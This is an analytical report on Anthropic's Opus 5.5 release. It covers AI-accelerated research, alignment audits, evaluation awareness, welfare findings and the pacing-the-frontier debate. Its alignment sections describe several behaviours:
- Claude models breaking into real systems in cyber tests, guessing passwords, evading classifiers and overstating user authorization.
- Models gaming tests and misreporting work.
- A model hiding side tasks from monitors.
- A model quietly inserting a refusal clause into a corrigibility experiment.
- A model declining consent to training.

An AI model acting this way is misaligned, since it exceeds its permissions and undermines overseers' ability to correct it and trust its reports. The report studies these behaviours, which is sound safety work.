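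Anthropic's published scores do support METR on one point, that someone who sees only the public releases could miss an acceleration. The top public model rose from 169.9 on the in-house index in June (Fable 5) to 179.4 in November (Fable 5.2), or 1.9 points a month. The unreleased models that Kaplan listed in December rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about 3.5 points a month. Three unreleased models over one autumn are too few to establish a trend. Mowshowitz makes the same argument as METR, and thinks that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace.

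The published estimates of the acceleration fall in a fairly narrow band:

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private Risk Report | August | 1.97 times |
| System card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz | September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz | October | About 1.7 times |
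| In-house index, including newer unreleased models | November | About 1.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | November | About 2 times |

The table shows that Anthropic was close to a doubling on at least one indicator before it released Opus 5.5. The figures come from different methods, so they aren't evidence that the pace slowed in September and then recovered.

### How progress can double while people still do the research

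A doubled pace seems at first hard to reconcile with a model that is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. A calculation by Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes the two seem even harder to reconcile.

Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a month, for a total of two. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, doubling the total to four requires three units from methods, so progress on methods has to triple. If methods originally contributed two thirds of the total, progress on them has to speed up by a factor of 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

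Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times as much effective labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost needed grows over time. Cotra's best guess for the current figure is about 10, and Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about 12.

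Cotra acknowledges that the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If computing power matters less than labor in finding new methods, the boost could be much smaller. The agreement with the staff's reports isn't strong confirmation, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

A model could make a researcher ten times as productive without being able to replace them. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work instantly, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the researcher would get through ten times as much, but the work would stop if they left. Anthropic can therefore be right that Opus 5.5 is no substitute for its scientists even if its models do most of the work. In that case, though, "far from substituting" would mislead readers about how much the models already contribute.

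### Whether November contradicts the September card

Anthropic changed its public position within about a week. At the start of November, it warned in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and, to Mowshowitz's annoyance, still didn't treat the threshold as met in the system card. The next day, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

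That statement is consistent with the card for Opus 5.5. In September Anthropic wrote that its measures did not show a doubling due to AI, and in November it still did not claim to have observed one in current models. The RSP counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without having observed a doubling.

It is unclear from the card's summary whether Anthropic already expected a doubling on 22 September, but the company had good reason to. Ten days earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. An early version of Mythos 5.2 also existed by then, since METR recorded its views on that model the day after Opus 5.5 came out.

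METR's assessment is harder to reconcile with the card. The faster progress it measured began in October 2025, so about eleven of the twelve months had passed when Opus 5.5 was released. Most of the acceleration had therefore already happened by September. Cotra concluded from the assessment and the RSP that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic can reply that METR's range extends down to 1.3, that AI didn't cause all of the increase, and that the faster pace had not yet been shown to last. These points are fair and the result was close, but the card's summary didn't present it that way.

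The August Risk Report has the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then, two months before Opus 5.5.

METR had read the private version of the report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

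METR would have preferred the public report to say "roughly two". The estimate was 1.97, with a margin of error many times larger than its 0.03 distance from two, so "less than two" was more precise than the evidence allowed. Readers of the September card had only the public version, so they couldn't know that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed two.

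## Alignment tests and what they can show

An *aligned* model does what its developer and users intend, stays within the limits they set and reports honestly on its work, even when nobody is checking. Opus 5.5 scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main alignment test. Yet Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low" for Opus 5.5, up from "very low" for Opus 5 two months earlier. The rating rose because it also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its own evidence, and Anthropic had become less certain of that evidence over the summer.

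### How the automated behavioral audit works

AI models play almost every part in the automated behavioral audit. Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 that works along the same lines. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model would destroy data to finish a job. The audit would go roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes a short brief, for instance "a full disk, and files the model must not delete".
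2. An *investigator* model turns the brief into a scenario. It invents a company and a server, and writes a system prompt that forbids deleting customer records.
3. The investigator plays the user, who is in a hurry and wants the disk cleared before a meeting.
4. The tested model runs a command to list the largest folders. No server exists, so the investigator makes up the output. The largest folder holds old customer records.
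5. The investigator keeps up the pressure over many turns. It can also go back and try a different approach.
6. A *judge* model reads the whole transcript and scores the tested model's conduct on each measure.

Franzen puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. In the version of the audit run on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured whether the model behaved harmfully, cooperated with misuse, misled users, was needlessly uncooperative, or did worrying things on its own initiative. Anthropic also scored character traits, cyberattacks outside the scope of the task, and behavior that would make the assessment less reliable.

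Averages over so many transcripts can hide rare but severe failures. Petri's judge scores each behavior from 1 (no sign of it) to 10 (an extreme case). If one model gets a single 10 and 1,999 ones, its average is 1.0045. A model with nine mild lapses, each scored 2, and 1,991 ones has the same average, though most people would much prefer the second model.

The number of scenarios also limits what the audit can detect. Even if a model behaved perfectly in all 2,000, its true failure rate in such situations could be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million. Failures should be rarer in ordinary work, because the investigator deliberately creates situations in which models tend to go wrong.

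### Opus 5.5 against other models

| Model, 2026 | Result on the behavioral audit | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Behind Opus 5 | Very low |
| Opus 5, July | Best up to then | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5, September | Best up to then | Low |

The Mythos 5.1 result also applies to Fable 5.1, which is the same model. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on "nearly every measure".

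Cooperation with misuse may be one of the exceptions. Opus 5 had cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested, while Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests in the agent tests. The audit and the agent tests use different scenarios, so Opus 5.5 could still have improved on the audit's measure of cooperation with misuse. But a company worried about employees misusing an agent should give more weight to the agent tests, which are closer to its situation.

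Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 has the best scores "of any model to date", but the comparison Franzen describes is with other Claude models, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better aligned than rival companies' models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Fallback models also affect alignment results. In a review of Opus 5's system card, Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4.8 took over when classifiers intervened during the audit, and that the combination scored as less aligned than Opus 5 alone. When Opus 5.5 hands a security request to Opus 4.8, the user likewise gets that model's behavior as well as its weaker skills.

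### Hard-to-reverse actions and given limits

The disk example illustrates Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep its limits. Deleting the customer records would be hard to reverse and would overstep the agent's limits. Moving them to another disk might be reversible but could still break a rule. A careful agent would stop and tell the user that the only large folder is off limits.

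Anthropic had also found such problems outside the audit, by monitoring how its staff used earlier models. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. Mowshowitz recounts one case in which it was accidentally locked out of a service and started guessing common passwords. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around a broken permission check by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started subagents with their permission checks turned off.

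For both models, Anthropic found these cases in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Still, if the true rate were 0.01% and each step counted as one completion, about 1% of 100-step runs would contain such a case. The monitors may also have missed some cases.

These actions can do harm even when the agent is trying to help. An agent that guesses passwords to finish a report can lock out a colleague or set off a security alarm. The user also learns that the limits set on the agent don't stop it. The claimed improvement in Opus 5.5 therefore matters to anyone who uses auto mode in Claude Code.

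### The incidents behind the new tests

Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents to its alignment testing for Opus 5.5. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published 13 days before the launch, describes four serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

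All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, and the systems it broke into were real. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

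Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins are rare in Anthropic's own testing, although the scan would have missed any that didn't leave the expected signs. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behavior by Mythos 5 in its own tests, which Anthropic planned to assess later.

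It is unclear how much of this was misalignment. The models were instructed to attack a target, and the testers had given them false information about it. But an employee who was told to practice on a dummy website and then found real customer orders on it should stop and ask.

A scenario modeled on these incidents could test that. An agent might have instructions to break into a practice machine on a closed network. After an hour, it finds a site with a real company's name, that morning's orders and working links to the rest of the internet. A good agent would stop and report that the network seems to be open, rather than carry on because its instructions used the word "simulation".

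Scenarios like this are hard to build because the model has to be given convincing evidence that a simulated target is real. A model that carries on may have correctly recognized the simulation, so the judge has to decide whether it did or whether it acted recklessly.

### Long and impossible tasks

Short scenarios miss problems that develop slowly. A user might forbid changes to the live database in the first message of a ten-hour session. By the eighth hour, Claude Code may have replaced that message with a summary that leaves out the rule. The model may also have spent hours on a plan that works only if it changes the database. A test that ends after 20 turns can't show whether the model would then make the change.

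Impossible tasks test a model's honesty. Suppose a developer asks the model to make all of an online shop's tests pass, but one test expects a delivery charge of $5 and another expects $6 for the same order, so no honest change can satisfy both. The model can report the contradiction, or make the tests pass by deleting one of them or writing code that detects which test is running.

Impossible tasks are unusually easy to grade, because any reported success proves that the model cheated or misreported its work. On an ordinary task, a judge has to work out whether a success was genuine. Tests of this kind are limited because real tasks are rarely so clearly impossible. A model might learn to admit that it can't complete a contradictory task and still cut corners on work that is merely very hard.

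Anthropic acknowledges that even the broader testing "still has limits", and it has kept developing the tests. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, the system card for Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on impossible tasks, escapes from closed test environments and publishing harmful code to public software libraries.

### Honesty about its own work, and gaming the test

The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show which honesty problems Opus 5.5 had to improve on. Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Opus 5 also made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall. A model can do both if it tries to answer more questions instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

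Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, to invent inputs it never received or to ignore explicit constraints. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged that the lie would do little harm. The drop in false reports of success probably matters more to most users, because the error can go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

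Honesty tests can also give misleadingly good results. Mowshowitz points out that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a benchmark for overconfidence, while Anthropic found overconfident answers elsewhere. Most likely, the benchmark doesn't capture the kind of overconfidence that users encounter.

Anthropic also looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, for example to hide a dangerous ability. It examined 18 suspicious transcripts from Opus 5. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to score more points but rejected it as "gaming" the test or as a "hack". Its low scores in those cases came from following the spirit of the task, not from the behavior the researchers feared. The model's internal activity was less reassuring, because on some tasks the model treated the work as a test and considered what the grader would or wouldn't care about.

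### What happens when a model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*. Made-up companies, convenient temptations and command output that another model wrote can all reveal that a scenario is a test.

A model can then improve its score just by getting better at spotting tests:

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
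|---|---|---|
| Bad conduct when it thinks the situation is real | 1% | 1% |
| Bad conduct when it recognizes a test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of audit scenarios it recognizes | 80% | 95% |
| Bad conduct the audit finds | 0.28% | 0.145% |

The audit would report that bad conduct had almost halved, although the newer model is no better behaved in real use.

How often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it suspects a test. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5 mentioned being tested less often than earlier models but was slightly better at telling tests from real use. It may have suspected tests less often during the audit, or just as often without mentioning it.

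Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Readers therefore can't tell how much of an improvement in audit scores is real. Monitoring everyday use is a useful check because nobody designed those situations as tests. The break-ins are also a useful check. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, but in the break-ins Claude attacked real systems after being told it was in a simulation. A model that thinks its actions in a simulation don't matter can do harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

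### Reasoning on the page and activity inside the model

Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic reads it for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the reasoning that determines a model's actions appears in the text. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic caught Opus 5 misrepresenting its real reasons in its written reasoning less often than before, but that more of the reasoning was illegible. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing a hidden side task undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Opus 5.5 matches Mythos 5.1 in most other abilities, so it may well match it in these too.

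A user's report from December shows how little a transcript can explain. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Opus 5.5 for an alignment experiment meant to train a model on made-up documents until it believed it was strongly *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct and retrain it. Lundqvist asked Opus 5.5 to make this belief convincing "even in extreme cases". In the instructions for producing the documents, Opus 5.5 included an exception Lundqvist had not asked for, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out "with its own hands" a change it finds abhorrent.

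The experiment then tested whether the trained model would consent to objectionable retraining. The model never consented, no matter how many of the documents it had trained on, although the same technique had instilled other unlikely beliefs. After repeated questions, Opus 5.5 replied that it had added the clause itself and that neither its notes nor the transcript recorded a reason.

Lundqvist suspects that Claude underperforms on tasks it doesn't like, but calls the evidence highly anecdotal. Opus 5.5 gave a more ordinary explanation, that it had probably copied a common idea. Models' accounts of their own motives are unreliable, so its answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Repeating the experiment many times, with and without the exception, would show whether the exception caused the failure and whether Opus 5.5 adds such exceptions only to projects that would make models more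 obedient.

The case still matters because it concerns alignment research, where a quiet change by the model can mislead people about how safe other models are. In Anthropic's test for this, Opus 5 compromised safety research in 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for an earlier Mythos model. But a test that looks for clear sabotage could easily miss one reasonable-sounding sentence in a long prompt.

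Researchers can study the numbers inside the model as it works instead of relying on what it writes. They look for patterns in these numbers that go with a particular idea, such as "this is a test" or "this is false". They can also weaken a pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves badly more often when the "this is a test" pattern is weakened, its original good behavior depended partly on detecting that it was being tested.

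With Opus 5, this work turned up behavior that the audit's judge might have missed. The model sometimes made up the user's consent to a destructive action. In other cases, it made a claim up while its internal activity represented that claim as false, so this was not an innocent error. But researchers can only find the patterns they know to look for, and the same activity can have more than one interpretation. The method is much better for confirming a suspicion than for establishing that nothing is wrong.

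### Claude models judging Claude models

Most of the reviewing models in Anthropic's alignment work are other versions of Claude. Like the AI judges of office work, they may share blind spots with the models they grade. For example, a Claude judge that favors a confident tone may score an overconfident answer well for honesty, and a second Claude judge would probably do the same.

It isn't practical to have people replace the judge, because every release involves thousands of long transcripts. Spot checks by people and judges from other companies would help. Planting known faults in transcripts to see how many the judge catches would be especially useful, because it measures the judge's error rate.

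Claude reviewers do find some faults in Anthropic's work. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the alignment assessment of Opus 5, and revised the text in response to an objection that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then took them back. Another objection in the review was that the assessment barely covered situations where several agents work together, which is a considerable gap because Claude Code can run hundreds of subagents.

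Anthropic also evaluates its own model. It chooses the scenarios and measures and decides which results go into the summary. Outside testing of Opus 5.5 does little to offset this on alignment, because METR did not assess the model. The UK AI Security Institute contributed alignment tests for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.2 in November, which are useful evidence about those closely related models.

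Anthropic publishes much that counts against it, including the break-ins and the faults of Mythos 5.1 described above. But an internal search missed the fourth break-in, and Anthropic found it only because it was preparing material for METR, an outside organization. Nobody can know how much else such searches have missed in work that no outsider has asked to see.

Anthropic had presented Opus 5 as its most aligned model. Mowshowitz's main objection is that the evidence showed only that it had the highest scores on automated alignment tests, "a very different fact about the world". If a company trains and selects models to do well on an audit, the audit gradually comes to measure how well the models have learned to pass it. Anthropic's wording for Opus 5.5 is better because it refers only to the audit. Mowshowitz does accept that the improvements in Opus 5 were probably real for the things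 Anthropic checks.

### Model welfare

The system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also cover *model welfare*, the question of whether a model has experiences that matter morally and, if so, how well it is doing. Anthropic runs automated interviews with the models about their circumstances, looks for expressions of distress in training and use, and offers them choices between being helpful and changing how they are treated.

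Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two models most closely related to Opus 5.5, gave similar results. Both took a mildly positive view of their circumstances and gave consistent answers in repeated interviews. When Mythos 5.1 expressed negative feelings in everyday use, it was almost always because it had failed at a task. Opus 5 gave a higher probability than earlier models had that it is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count for their own sake.

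The two models differed more in their preferences. Opus 5 more often asked for ways to give its views, such as being consulted about its successor's development. Mythos 5.1 most often chose to receive information, for instance about harmful mistakes it had made.

Training shapes what a model writes about itself, so a model trained to sound content will sound content whether or not it feels anything. Both models raised this problem themselves. Opus 5 often wrote that it can't reliably observe its own workings. Mythos 5.1 often wrote that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Its most consistent statement was that it would not consent to training that shapes such self-reports.

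These doubts may come from training, since people have written a lot about how unreliable AI self-reports are. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about experience. The choices are somewhat better evidence, because a model has to give up some helpfulness to get what it chooses, but training affects choices too. The findings are most useful for spotting changes between models, such as a sudden rise in distress. Anthropic judged the welfare of both models to be much like that of earlier ones.

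### Why the risk rating went from "very low" to "low"

In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary of their system card originally gave the rating as "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June to match the body, so an early copy gives the false impression that the rating never changed. On 24 July, Anthropic also rated the risk as "very low" for Opus 5, though it considered the risk higher than for models from before Mythos Preview.

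Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it lowered its confidence and rated the risk "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It did not say that Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous than its predecessors. Anthropic kept the new rating for Opus 5.5, despite that model's better audit scores.

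One of the break-ins dates from January, so the better ratings Anthropic gave its models in June and July don't mean those models were safer than the ones it rated in September. The earlier ratings were probably too confident. Anthropic was right to change the rating when it learned that its tests and searches could miss serious behavior for months.

The August Risk Report gives the full argument for the rating. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It then considers misalignment it hasn't found, which could be *context-dependent* (showing only in certain situations) or *pervasive* (affecting the model's conduct generally).

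Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected "very unlikely" and gives four lines of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models
- experiments in which it deliberately used training designed to produce bad behavior
- the particular training these models received
- the results of their alignment assessments

Each of these four arguments alone supports a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each made hidden misalignment four times less likely, together they would make it 256 times less likely. But the experience with earlier models and the latest assessments both rely on tests that a model might recognize. If that flaw made both worthless, the remaining two would make hidden misalignment only 16 times less likely.

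Anthropic considers it "likely" that its monitoring and other protections would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent one from pervasive misalignment, the worst case. The rating therefore depends heavily on pervasive misalignment being very unlikely, and evaluation awareness weakens that claim more than any other part of the argument.

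Anthropic thinks its own use of its models is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than its customers' use. Inside the company, models write code and help build their successors, so a misaligned model would have more opportunities to weaken security or undermine safety research. Customers choosing between Opus 5.5 and another model can learn little from the rating about whether an agent will, for example, delete the wrong folder. The behavioral audit and the monitoring of everyday use are better guides to such mistakes.

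Mowshowitz, who disputes Anthropic's verdict on AI research, tentatively agreed in November that misalignment risk was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. The same rating is easier to accept for Opus 5.5 because it is less capable, unless the tests missed a fault in Opus 5.5 that Mythos 5.2 doesn't have.

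## Releasing a new model days after calling for a slowdown

In its announcement, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as its first release since calling for "pacing the frontier". Dario Amodei had made that call ten days earlier. The launch was compatible with the slowdown as he defined it, but it fits less well with his stated reasons for wanting one.

### What Amodei asked companies to slow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A company that meets those conditions can presumably keep releasing models.

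Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

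His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
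3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself. The second and third steps, which would actually limit the pace, depend on others.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He believes today's models are capable enough for this, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, commented on Amodei's essay and was not convinced that the proposed measures address the danger Amodei describes.

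### The case against the launch

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also objected that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring its rivals to adopt tests it already runs.

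Karpf wrote five days before Opus 5.5 came out. When news of the model leaked, a Chinese technology account, 夕小瑶科技说, made the charge about Opus 5.5 itself. It wrote in 华尔街见闻's *曝 Claude 跳过 5.2，直奔 Opus 5.5，周二发布* ("Claude reportedly skips 5.2 and goes straight to Opus 5.5, out on Tuesday") that Anthropic was saying one thing and doing another.

The same article gives figures from Anthropic that are relevant to Amodei's first worry. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that a person sets the goal and supervises while Claude does most of the work. Anthropic's researchers could use Opus 5.5 whether or not the company sold it, so the release did not directly speed up this work, but it could do so indirectly by bringing in money and putting pressure on competitors.

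If a typical job costs 40% less, the same budget pays for two thirds more jobs. 李 reports in *Anthropic呼吁放慢开发后首次上新* ("Anthropic's first new model since calling for slower development") that Anthropic also raised several usage limits for subscribers by 20% or 25%. More use can mean more revenue, which pays for the computing power behind the next model. Competitors then have to cut their prices or improve their own models to keep their customers.

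*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's whole strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, arguing that this induces them to race towards superintelligence too. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate and a company in second place can also set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes part of this, saying that a leading company can do more to pull others upward but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

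From the outside, the months after the essay don't look like a slowdown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within 58 days of the essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2.

The launch looks better on Amodei's second worry. A cheaper model makes a swarm cheaper to run, but Opus 5.5 also seems to behave better than the models it replaced. Reuters, in a story published by BNN Bloomberg, reported Anthropic's claim that it is 85% less likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to try to get around its limits. According to 李, Anthropic rated the remaining attempts as minor and said the model had reported them itself.

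If customers spent the whole 40% saving on running more agents, the agents would do 1.67 times as much work. With 0.15 times as many attempts per job, the total number of attempts would still fall by three quarters. This assumes that the model behaves in real use as it did in Anthropic's tests, and it doesn't account for how much harm each attempt could do.

### How far Opus 5.5 moved the frontier

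One defense of the launch is that Opus 5.5 was only about as capable as Fable 5.1, which had already been on sale for three weeks. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, which also calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model".

Opus 5.5 arrived three weeks after Fable 5.1, but its lead over that model on Anthropic's in-house capability index amounts to roughly six weeks of progress at the average pace of the company's public models between June and November.

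The defense is more convincing when applied to the industry as a whole. GPT-6 Astra was already public and roughly as capable overall, and Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model by September, so the launch did little to raise the highest level of ability anyone had reached. But it made that level much cheaper and available to far more people.

The model also existed before the essay. METR had access for 10 business days before the release, so it must have received a version by about 8 September, four days before Amodei published. Anthropic could still decide when to sell Opus 5.5, but by then it could no longer avoid the cost of developing it or most of the speed-up from having it.

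### What outside testing confirmed

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to confirm that a company had taken adequate time to align and safeguard its model. METR's test doesn't meet that standard, because it covered AI research ability and not alignment. It also can't have been a response to the essay, since METR already had the model when the essay came out.

Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap, but they came too late for Opus 5.5. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that SecureBio and Accenture also have people inside the company.

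Karpf doubts that placing evaluators inside the company will work without a law requiring it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also expects pay to be a problem. Evaluators paid a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and evaluators paid the same will depend on people invested in the company. These are good reasons to want public funding and a legal right of access, but weaker reasons to reject the arrangement in the meantime, because an evaluator inside the company can see training data and internal results that METR could not see in a ten-day test.

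### Whether Anthropic should have held back alone

Anthropic had argued before the launch that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. Downes takes the quotation from the newsletter The Deep View.

After *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared an extract from Amodei's second essay on LessWrong, a reader called RogerDearnaley put numbers on a similar argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

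How bad it is for Anthropic to stay in the race depends on whether it wins and on how its presence affects the other companies. If it has an even chance of winning, staying in gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops. But if competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry and lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten points, stopping is better. Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree mostly about the size of that effect, which nobody has measured.

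The argument is also about leaving the race, and delaying Opus 5.5 would have been a much smaller step. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.1, so if it had waited a few weeks, it would have lost some revenue but probably kept its place at the frontier. For the same reason, waiting would have done little for safety unless Anthropic had used the time to improve the model or its safeguards, or other companies had waited too.

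*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the response of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within about an hour of each other.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In November, Anthropic did hold back alone. In the second essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he announced three separate restrictions on Anthropic's own work:

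- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident lay behind the delay.
- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported this pause, which has no fixed end.
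- **Use in research.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Some news reports treated the first two as one and described a six-week delay to a release. The release pause could be shorter or longer than six weeks because it depends on the classifiers.

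Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to cost it much. Critics had already pressed Anthropic to go further on the day it went public, when more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

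Amodei wants the law to require similar steps of every frontier company. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with capabilities (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

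### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to assess the steps. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

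The two statements can both be true. A six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead but hardly change when the technology arrives, because research continues meanwhile. Anthropic can apply what it learns to the postponed training run and keep improving models it has already pretrained. By November, these models included an unreleased one well ahead of Fable 5.2.

This also gives some weight to a question from another LessWrong reader, Archimedes, who asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but embedded evaluators could check whether the run was originally scheduled to start in November.

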